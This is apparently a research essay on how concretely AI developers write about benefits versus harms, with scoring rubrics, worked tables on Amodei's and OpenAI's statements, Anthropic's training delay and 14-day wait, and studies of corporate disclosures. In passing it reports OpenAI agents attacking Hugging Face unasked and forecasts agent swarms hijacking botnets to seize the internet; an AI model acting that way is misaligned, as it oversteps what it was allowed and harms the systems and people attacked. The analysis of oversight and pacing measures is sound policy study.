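| Plan | Work with research institutions on Alzheimer's, starting with how the disease develops and how to detect it, in a programme led by Jacob Trefethen | Improve detection, prevention and mitigation of biological threats, in a programme led by Wojciech Zaremba |

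Only comparisons along a row are fair. A coder can score the plans on the usual five elements, but a forecast has no trigger or responsible party because nobody is promising to act. It needs its own list:

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Great benefits", "new challenges" | A kind of outcome, such as faster medical research | An outcome readers would recognise if it happened |
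| Size | None | "Large", "unprecedented" | A number or range |
| Date | None | "Soon", "already" | A year or range of years |
| Mechanism | None | A cause, with steps missing | The steps from AI to the outcome |
| Test | No evidence could count against it | Some evidence could, but readers would have to judge it | A public measure would settle it |

Under these rules, Taylor's benefit forecast gets 1 point out of 10, for its outcome, and the harm forecast gets 1, for its date. The two plans get 7 each: 2 for trigger because they already apply, 2 for a named leader, and 1 each for action, deadline and test. The deadline gets only 1 because the only time limit is one year, and it applies to a budget of at least $1 billion that these programmes share with others.

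Within each row, which compares plan with plan or forecast with forecast, the scores for harms and benefits are the same. But someone who compared the harm plan with the benefit forecast would conclude that the Foundation was six points more concrete about harms, and someone who compared the benefit plan with the harm forecast would conclude that it was six points more concrete about benefits.

These scores are illustrative, and a three-point scale misses some differences. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* calls the life sciences programme "the most developed" and lists its three areas of work. The programme on harms also has three areas, but the Alzheimer's plan is more detailed and includes, for example, new uses for already approved drugs. To capture this difference, a coder could also ask readers which passage in each pair is more specific.

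The verb needs to be recorded separately, as it does for plans. In the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that AI "will" speed up biological research and help to develop new cures, but that malicious people "could" misuse the same abilities to design harmful pathogens. The two forecasts are about equally detailed, but the verbs show different levels of confidence. The verb also affects how a forecast can be tested, because a forecast that an attack "could" happen is not wrong even if no attack ever does. A stated probability would help, because readers can check over many forecasts whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time.

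### What belongs in none of the cells

Some statements that look like forecasts or plans describe something that has already happened. Anthropic's figure for how quickly the World Health Organization can now write an Ebola report is one example. It is fair to compare it with an account of a past harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but not with a warning about future harms. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, has useful coding rules that separate a company's current use of AI from its intentions to use it, and harms that AI has already caused from possible risks.

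Companies also warn investors that their AI products may disappoint. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of American company filings, excludes warnings that AI may merely fail to deliver what the business expected, because such failures hurt only the business. Without this exclusion, a company could appear frank about harms by writing at length about its own commercial risks.

Counting mentions of a danger doesn't solve the problem either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledged each of 24 AI risks. Of those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's. The study counted an acknowledgement even if the company described no response, so these figures don't show how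 many companies plan to prevent these harms.

### How the choice of documents can decide the result

The choice of documents can bias the comparison, since safety frameworks contain almost nothing about benefits and product launches almost nothing about harms. Executives' essays can be just as one-sided. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explains that his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described a world that had already dealt with the risks, while the new one tries to map them. If a researcher scored only one of these essays, that choice would determine most of the result.

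A fair comparison pairs a passage about harms with a similar passage about benefits. Ideally, both come from the same document and concern the same subject, as Zaremba's forecasts about biology do. If no document covers both sides, the next best choice is two documents by the same author from the same period. Amodei's two essays are a weaker match because they are 15 months apart, which is a long time in AI.

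Matching can make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company publishes a product launch announcement and a safety framework, which contain 40 plans between them. The plans in the announcement are all fairly definite because the product is finished, while those in the framework are all less definite.

| Invented document | Benefit plans | Average score | Harm plans | Average score |
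|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 18 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Safety framework | 2 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

If a researcher pools the documents, the averages are

Benefit plans: (18 × 7 + 2 × 4)/20 = 6.7

Harm plans: (2 × 7 + 18 × 4)/20 = 4.3

The company's plans for harms and its promises of benefits are equally concrete within each document, with both scoring 7 in the launch and 4 in the framework. The apparent 2.4-point lead for benefits comes entirely from where the company put its plans.

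The matched result is the right one for judging whether the company's writers become vaguer when they turn from benefits to harms. It doesn't entirely clear the company, which chose to put nearly all its plans for harms in its vaguer document. Someone who read everything it published would learn less about those plans than about its plans for benefits. Matching also relies on very few passages, since the launch has only two harm plans and the framework only two benefit plans. A careful researcher would report both the matched and unmatched results, along with the number of pairs.

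### A paired comparison of state policy reports

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs to compare how American states write about the benefits and risks of AI. It analyses reports from 18 state committees that advise on AI policy. Each report gets one score for benefits and another for risks in each of nine areas, such as health, education and agriculture. A score of 0 means that the report doesn't mention them, 1 that it mentions them briefly, and 2 that it discusses them in substance, for example in a separate section or with several examples. This gives 18 × 9 = 162 pairs of scores, each for one report and one area.

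Benefits scored higher than risks overall. In government services, benefits received 30 of the 36 possible points and risks received 21. In health, benefits received 23 and risks received 17. Risks in agriculture did not appear in any report.

Migineishvili and colleagues checked the pattern with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the total ranks of the pairs favouring each side. The p-value was below 0.0001, meaning that a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times if neither side tended to score higher.

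That calculation treats the 162 pairs as independent, although nine of them come from each report and one committee may be enthusiastic about everything. The researchers also fitted models that allowed for similarities within states and areas. In these models, each extra point raised by about 68 per cent the odds that a score belonged to a benefit rather than a risk. The estimate was the same to three decimal places whichever grouping they used, so the adjustment seems to have changed very little. A simpler check would be to add up each state's scores and compare the 18 pairs of totals.

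A bigger concern is that the committees often discussed risks in general terms instead of area by area. Eleven of the 18 reports mentioned discrimination or toxic content, for example. A committee that wrote ten pages about biased algorithms without linking them to health or education could still get 0 for risks in both areas. Part of the gap may reflect how the committees organised their reports. Also, one researcher applied the final codes to all the reports before the others reviewed the findings, so we don't know how often independent readers would agree.

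The study is a good model for pairing passages, but it measures how much attention governments give to benefits and risks, not how concrete developers are about them. Its scores also mix forecasts with plans, because a report could earn 2 points through either examples or recommendations. The committees' plans for harms were often vague. One recommendation was to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". The researchers didn't score plans for benefits on the same scale, so the study can't show whether those were any less vague.

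### When a gap is reasonable

Even in a well-matched comparison, a developer may have a good reason to be vaguer about harms than about benefits, because some details are dangerous to publish. A company can safely explain how its model might help to design a vaccine, but explaining exactly how the model could help make a virus more contagious would help the people the company wants to stop.

A coder can allow for this by leaving the mechanism out of both scores in a pair. Suppose a benefit forecast scores 6 out of 10, including 2 for its mechanism, and the matching harm forecast scores 4 out of 10, with 0 for its mechanism. Without the mechanism, both score 4 out of 8. The coder should do this only if the company says that it has withheld the detail and explains why, because companies also withhold details to protect a competitive advantage, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Omitting a deadline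 or a responsible office should still count against a company, since disclosing either wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Many harms depend on attackers, who can change their methods. Zaremba says the Foundation will favour "pathogen-agnostic" protection, which works against many different germs, because attackers could use AI to create a wide range of threats. A plan to stop one named virus would be more specific but probably less useful. A coder should therefore give full marks to a plan that promises a definite result, even if it doesn't name a specific threat. An example is a promise to detect any new pathogen within five days of its reaching a city's sewage.

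The size of the risks also depends, Amodei argues, on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. A single figure would therefore be misleading, but a developer could give two, one for the risk with its safeguards and one for the risk without them. A coder should accept such conditional forecasts as readily as unconditional ones. Benefits are uncertain too, and depend on more than the developer's skill. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) note in *Public Data for Health* that 90 per cent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials.

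The last reason is that products have budgets and launch dates, while a possible attack has neither. A coder can allow for this by comparing plans at similar stages, such as a finished product with a safeguard already in use, or one long-term research goal with another. The coder should also record budgets separately, since money isn't one of the five elements.

This excuse only partly holds, because a developer that can't predict when an attack will happen can still set dates for its own work, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. Plans to prevent harm can also have budgets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will offer AI tools, training and technical help, starting with organisations that run essential services in the United States. Plans for benefits, meanwhile, can lack dates. Mahajan and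 Trefethen announce more than $125 million in grants and describe three projects, but they don't say when any of the three will finish. One of the projects will collect data on hundreds of tumours to help develop personalised cancer vaccines.

A budget is a useful test only if the organisation later reports how much it spent and on what. The OpenAI Foundation has since written that it is "well on our way" to investing the $1 billion Taylor announced, without saying how much it has invested so far. Even a final total wouldn't show how much went towards preventing harms, because the budget also covers benefits.

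Each of these allowances gives the coder some discretion, and a coder who invents them after seeing the scores can explain away almost any gap. It is safer to write them down before reading the passages and to publish the results with and without them.

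## Are developers' essays and statements more specific about benefits than about harms?

No published study seems to score AI developers' statements about benefits and harms on the same scale. A small illustrative reading of five essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, found mixed results. In 2024 he was much more specific about benefits, because he chose to write almost entirely about them. In 2026 he was usually at least as specific about harms as about benefits. His firmest plans, announced in November 2026, all concern harms, but forecasters expect the best-known one to delay dangerous AI by only a few days.

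### Choosing and scoring the passages

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and its Part 2 on 30 November. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a comparable text, *People must remain in control of the future*.

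For the first four essays, this section compares the most specific forecast of benefit with the most specific forecast of harm, on related subjects where possible. For the two texts of 30 November, it uses forecasts or aims from the opening paragraphs. The points follow the order of the two scales already described: outcome, size, date, mechanism and test for forecasts, and trigger, action, responsible party, deadline and test for plans. The section also uses the plan scale for proposals about what other people should do, although these don't bind the writer.

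| Text | Kind | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Forecast | Decades of medical progress in 5–10 years: 2+2+1+2+1 = 8 | No match |
| January 2026 | Forecast | Economic growth of 10–20% a year: 2+2+0+1+1 = 6 | Half of entry-level office jobs displaced in 1–5 years: 2+2+2+1+1 = 8 |
| June 2026 | Forecast | More and better drugs: 2+1+1+1+1 = 6 | Biological weapons that threaten millions: 2+2+1+0+0 = 5 |
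| September 2026 | Forecast | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years: 2+1+2+0+1 = 6 | AI agents able to take over the internet in 6–12 months: 2+2+2+1+1 = 8 |
| Part 2 | Forecast | "Incredible" gains in medicine and science: 1+1+0+0+0 = 2 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons: 2+1+0+1+0 = 4 |
| June 2026 | Proposal | Regulators set standards for AI methods in drug approval: 2+1+2+1+1 = 7 | Outsiders test powerful models: 1+2+1+1+1 = 6 |
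| September 2026 | Plan | No match | Give outside evaluators access: 2+2+0+1+1 = 6 |
| Part 2 | Plan | No match | Delay the next model's training: 2+2+0+2+1 = 7 |
| Part 2 | Plan | No match | Wait 14 days before using a new model for research: 1+1+0+2+1 = 5 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Plan | Keep building smarter AI: 2+1+0+0+0 = 3 | Limit superintelligence: 1+1+0+0+0 = 2 |

Four of Amodei's essays have a forecast on each side. Their averages are

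Benefits: (6 + 6 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5

Harms: (8 + 5 + 8 + 4)/4 = 6.25

Harms score higher for specificity than benefits in three of the four pairs. This is weak evidence of a pattern, since four tosses of a fair coin have a 5 in 16 chance of giving at least three heads. A second reader could also score several of the passages a point higher or lower, and nobody has checked how closely two readers would agree.

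Essays are also only one kind of writing, and documents for investors could easily contain more figures on benefits than on harms. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of the September essay, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning everything that possible customers might spend.

### How the balance shifted

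Amodei deliberately made *Machines of Loving Grace* detailed because he thought a concrete vision would do more for the discussion than a hedged, abstract one. He predicted that sufficiently powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and listed results such as preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease. He also explained that this might happen through AI speeding up the few discoveries that drive most of the progress. The forecast loses a point for its date because the five to ten years begin only when such AI arrives, and another for its test because nobody can observe how much biologists would have achieved without AI. Giving the essay a zero for harms would be unfair, since Amodei left the risks out on purpose.

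*The Adolescence of Technology* is mainly about risks, and its forecast about work is one of Dario Amodei's most specific. He warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also suggested that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible, but he did not say when. Official statistics could provide evidence against either forecast, though readers would have to judge how many of the job losses AI had caused.

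Amodei hedged more in other places. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He mostly agreed that AI might progress more slowly than Amodei expects, but he thought it unreasonable to suggest that the risks people worry about today might not materialise at all, even as AI becomes more capable. Such a hedge also makes a forecast harder to test, because no outcome could show it was wrong.

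The June essay is the only one that is more specific about benefits than about harms. Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, make drugs safer and more effective, and provide treatments for diseases that doctors have never treated successfully. He gives no figures and admits that nobody knows exactly how this will happen. On harms, he writes that AI might produce biological weapons "that could threaten millions" and that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity. If the scoring left out mechanism, which would be dangerous to publish for a weapon, both forecasts would score 5 out of 8.

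His June proposals are also about equally specific on harms and benefits. For harms, he wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party of every model above some threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. For benefits, he wants drug regulators to consider setting standards now for accepting AI-based methods, such as software that predicts whether a drug is toxic. The drug proposal scores a point more because it names the agencies, but it only asks them to consider acting, while the testing would be mandatory. Neither proposal commits Anthropic to anything. The company says only that it intends to provide substantial financial backing for its plans on testing and on job losses.

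In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Checking this forecast depends on what counts as a cure. He had written in June that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. A drug that entered the process in September 2026 would be approved in 2033 or 2034, too late for the early end of his forecast. For patients to have most of these cures by 2036, the candidates would have to enter by about 2029, unless approval becomes faster. Amodei wants faster approval, so his forecast depends partly on a political change that he doesn't mention alongside it.

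Amodei's warning in the same essay is more exact. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he predicts what a swarm "could be capable of", the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute him, although tests of the models available by then would provide some evidence.

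By November the forecasts of both benefits and harms had become vaguer. Part 2 gives no figures or dates when it discusses the benefits, or when it discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Amodei adds that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. One reader might take that to mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and another 1 in a million, and the two would want very different policies.

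### What Anthropic had done, and what it had only promised

The specific statements in Part 2 are about Anthropic itself. They include what it had already done, what it was still doing, and what it wanted governments to require.

| Measure | Status on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Done |
| Dozens of technical staff move to safety and security work | Done |
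| More than 100 other employees move | Under way, with no finishing date |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model during further testing | Done |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | In force until Anthropic's misuse filters improve, with no date |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | In force for at least six weeks, until January |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Promised "as an experiment", with no end date |
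| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every frontier developer | Proposed for legislation |
| Government power to block training and release | Proposed for legislation |

Some news reports treated separate delays as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a single decision to hold back a model's release and limit its use by employees, which would give researchers six more weeks. But the passages it quotes are about earlier delays to release and internal use, while the six weeks apply to the pretraining of a different model that doesn't exist yet. The distinction matters to anyone checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because the public will see when it releases a model but may never learn when it started training one.

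The delay scores 7 because it specifies a minimum length and a definite action. The condition for ending it is much less clear. Anthropic will wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but Amodei doesn't say what would satisfy the company. He also says no incident prompted the delay, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has fixed a particular problem.

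Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the dozens of staff who have already moved came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, and that they will work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The next group of more than 100 includes several senior leaders. These are large commitments of scarce people, but readers can't tell how much the company's priorities have changed without knowing how many people remain on the old teams.

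In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a candid reason that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. By 30 November, less than twelve weeks later, METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had people inside the company with "employee-like access".

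The evaluators are also why the training delay and the 14-day wait each get a point for their test. Their job includes verifying that Anthropic keeps its commitments, so they could notice if someone started a training run early. Outsiders would still depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

### How much would the 14-day wait rule out?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment in full. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

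The promise gives an exact number of days, but Anthropic has to interpret almost everything else. It decides whether a model advances the frontier, and a slightly better version of an existing model might not count, even if several such versions added up to a large improvement. Anthropic also decides when training has finished, and the wording doesn't cover using a partly trained version before then. A lot of research also serves two purposes. Suppose engineers use a new model on its third day to speed up the software that runs safety tests, and the same software later makes ordinary training faster. Whether that breaks the promise depends on what the work was "aimed at".

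Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period than Anthropic will commit to alone. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, between four and six and a half times as long as Anthropic's, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so regulators would face the same question of what counts. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a rule that binds every American developer wouldn't put one of them behind the others. But a reader who remembers only the figure of 60 to 90 days will wrongly think Anthropic has promised to wait that long.

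The other legal proposals vary in how complete they are. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei suggests blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is an "if-then" safety framework with government as the responsible party. CyberScoop adds that he suggests giving the job to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the thresholds and the matching safeguards, which are the hard part, are still unspecified.

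An essay can also leave out choices that a bill has to make. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". In October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei may have changed his mind since, or he may think the draft fits within "most areas"; the essay's wording is compatible with both.

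### Would the measures slow dangerous AI down?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay pushes back their arrival by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can test new methods on its existing models and start the postponed run with better methods.

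The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the time when AI takes over AI research, the median estimate is that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes for this estimate that the law begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these figures are the middle of very wide ranges.

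In September, Amodei argued that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down provided "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Four weeks is about 8 per cent of one year. He was writing about pacing by the whole industry, and he calls the 14-day wait only a first small step, so he hasn't broken a promise. But the comparison shows how much his plan depends on laws that don't exist yet.

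These estimates measure delay, but the stated purpose of the six weeks is to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the time well, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. Nobody outside the company can estimate that benefit, because Amodei doesn't say how secure the weights are now or how secure they must be before training starts.

He does describe what the company would lose, and calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if the forecasters are right. A company with a three-month lead, or about 13 weeks, would give up nearly half of it, but the world would gain little time if competitors kept going. A reader replying to StanislavKrym's post about the delay also argued that the staff moves were a sacrifice, which critics who looked only at the six weeks were missing.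 Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher after the announcement, though rumours that weekend of a breakthrough against encryption may also have affected the price.

Olle Häggström, the writer who quoted the 14-day commitment, considers it almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. At first he took Amodei to be proposing to slow down to 50, and he now thinks 85 would be closer. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. The waits would then add up to at most

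6 × 14 = 84 days

### Can careful companies make the risk "very small"?

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more to the assumption behind Amodei's measures than to the measures themselves. He is frustrated that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. He says Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

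Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top". By showing that responsible practices are possible, a leading company can attract staff and customers and push its competitors to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says competitors then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that the same strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. He thinks even the "top" is badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of this influence from second place, so Mowshowitz doubts that the benefits justify trying to lead.

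In reply, Amodei can point to what Anthropic has given up. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended the company in October by listing costly decisions, including holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic has already acted on these decisions and their cost can be measured, so they are better evidence than a promise. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see. A list compiled by Anthropic's own chief executive isn't enough to establish how often each of these happens.

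Lifland disputes the same assumption with an argument that is easier to test. His group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

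If Amodei had written that a year of extra safety work could cut the chance of catastrophe from, say, 10 per cent to 1 per cent, his critics could dispute either number or ask what the work would involve. Because he wrote "very small" instead, it is hard to tell whether he and his critics disagree about the size of the risk, how quickly research can reduce it, or how much risk is acceptable.

They agree on more of the practical proposals. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. Mowshowitz strongly agrees that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Karpf's main question about the September essay was whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Part 2 partly answers this, because Amodei asks for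 a government that can block his own company's models.

### OpenAI and the other developers

The opening of OpenAI's statement is vague about both benefits and harms. Altman and Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments, but they give no examples or figures there. They also plan to continue building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, without a date or a measure for either plan. The score of 3 against 2 is practically a tie.

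Altman was slightly more specific on social media. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. These are conditions for raising the limits, but readers still can't tell whether today's models are near them. In September, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala), he had backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

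Judging OpenAI on these passages alone would be unfair, because the opening is usually the most general part of a text. The company has been far more specific elsewhere. Its August rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes scored 7, the same as Anthropic's training delay, so the two companies are level on their best recent plans for harms. OpenAI has also acted without a precise promise. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

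The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI don't apply to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Scoring those three fairly would require a recent text from each company's leader that discusses both benefits and harms. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, as Karpf notes, but endorsing someone else's plan doesn't show how specific Musk is about his own.

### What large listed companies acknowledge

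The widest survey of what businesses say about AI's harms covers Google and Meta. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT FutureTech, a research group, took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded each relevant passage, and people reviewed the result for every company and every risk. The researchers invited 173 of the companies to correct mistakes or add documents, and 16 replied.

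Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and damage to the value of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned competitive pressure to neglect safety or the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, although a panel of 272 experts had put both among the most severe risks.

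Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. Discrimination is familiar and often illegal, so a company's lawyers already know how to write about it. Few businesses other than developers could do anything about misalignment, though, so one might expect developers to discuss it.

This finding doesn't contradict the essays, in which Amodei discusses loss of control at length. The study omits Anthropic and OpenAI because both were private companies on the sampling date. It also covers annual reports, and a chief executive who writes freely about misalignment in an essay may run a company whose annual report never mentions it. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November 2026, so a repeat of the survey could compare its essays with its annual reports.

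Saeri and colleagues did not score statements about benefits, so their results can't show whether listed companies are more specific about benefits than about harms. Even the 15 per cent that acknowledged misalignment may have no plan to prevent it.

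## Do developers with more concrete plans behave better?

Nobody has yet shown that AI developers with more concrete plans behave more safely. Research on other corporate promises gives the idea some support. In recent years, companies with vaguer climate commitments increased their total emissions faster, and companies that wrote about security in terms of actions were less likely to be breached later. But what companies write predicts their conduct less well once they have all learned what readers expect.

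### What would validate a score?

A concreteness score is a valid guide to conduct if it predicts what companies do later. To test this, a researcher could score every company's framework on 1 January. Over the next year, someone who hadn't seen the scores could record whether each company ran its tests on time and published its safety reports by release day. The score would be a useful guide if companies with higher scores did better, even after allowing for their size and resources.

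With only a dozen frameworks, such a study could detect only a very strong relationship. Among twelve companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A true correlation of 0.3 would still be useful to know about, but a researcher would need about 85 companies to have a good chance of detecting it.

Comparing individual commitments would provide more data but introduce a bias. Precise promises will seem to fail more often, even if the companies that make them are more careful. For example, one of Anthropic's seemed to fail when a round of tests finished three days late.

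Counting accidents can mislead too. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, public databases link OpenAI to more AI incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Anthropic also ranks high among the companies that were still private. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best scores in SaferAI's rating, but they also have huge numbers of users and constant press coverage. A fair comparison would need something like incidents per million users.

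Much of the relevant conduct is also hidden inside companies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too low for a company that is careful but writes little, and too high for one that writes detailed commitments but doesn't follow through. Without independent audits, they say, outsiders can't tell the two apart. They suggest that bringing the typical framework up to the best published clauses could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which they did not test.

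Developers also revise their frameworks, which makes the comparison even harder. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Someone who scored only the final version would mark xAI down for vagueness but miss the more worrying fact that Grok 4 had already exceeded thresholds xAI had proposed.

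### Do vague climate promises predict emissions?

The cheap talk index, the share of a company's climate commitments that are non-specific, is the closest thing to a concreteness score that researchers have compared with conduct. Bingler and colleagues calculated it for 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large listed companies, covering 2010 to 2020. They tested whether companies with more cheap talk had faster emissions growth, controlling for country and for yearly changes within each sector.

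Over the whole decade, cheap talk was not significantly linked to growth in emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy (p = 0.38) or in total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers (p = 0.86). From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster (p < 0.001), but the result for their own operations and purchased energy depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The paper's published summary, that cheap talk correlates with higher emissions growth, is therefore fair for the later years but not for the whole decade.

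Companies with more cheap talk in one year also had more bad environmental news in the next. This link was weak over the full period (p = 0.08) and clearer after 2017 (p = 0.01). But companies with more bad news also made vaguer commitments, perhaps to repair their reputations, so vagueness may be a sign that something has already gone wrong.

None of this shows that clearer wording would reduce emissions. A company that plans to expand may keep its climate promises vague because it knows its emissions will rise. Investors can still treat vague promises as a warning sign, but a regulator who forced the company to write more precisely might not change its plans.

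### What happens when everyone writes the same thing?

Since 2011, American companies have had official guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks to investors. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compared companies' disclosures with the security incidents they later reported. Before the guidance, whether a company mentioned cybersecurity risk at all was related to later incidents, but afterwards the relationship was no longer significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to mention the risk regardless of their exposure.

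The length of the disclosures was still related to later incidents, and so was their content. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, trained a model to predict breaches from the wording of security disclosures. *Essays on information security from an economic perspective*, which contains an earlier version of the work, reports that disclosures with action-oriented terms were less likely to precede an incident. This is some of the best available support for scoring what a company says it will do instead of counting the dangers it mentions.

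Climate talk shows a similar pattern. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024) studied executives' calls with investors at 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. If a company's executives talked about climate more than its characteristics would suggest, the company tended to cut its carbon dioxide emissions later. But in an earlier version of the study, only answers to questions still predicted cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement; prepared remarks no longer did, apparently because climate had become a standard topic. In the United States, climate talk did not predict cuts.

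Safety frameworks consist entirely of prepared text. If the same thing happens with frameworks, a researcher may learn more from a chief executive's answer to an unexpected question about pausing than from the framework's paragraph on pausing.

### Can compulsory reporting change conduct?

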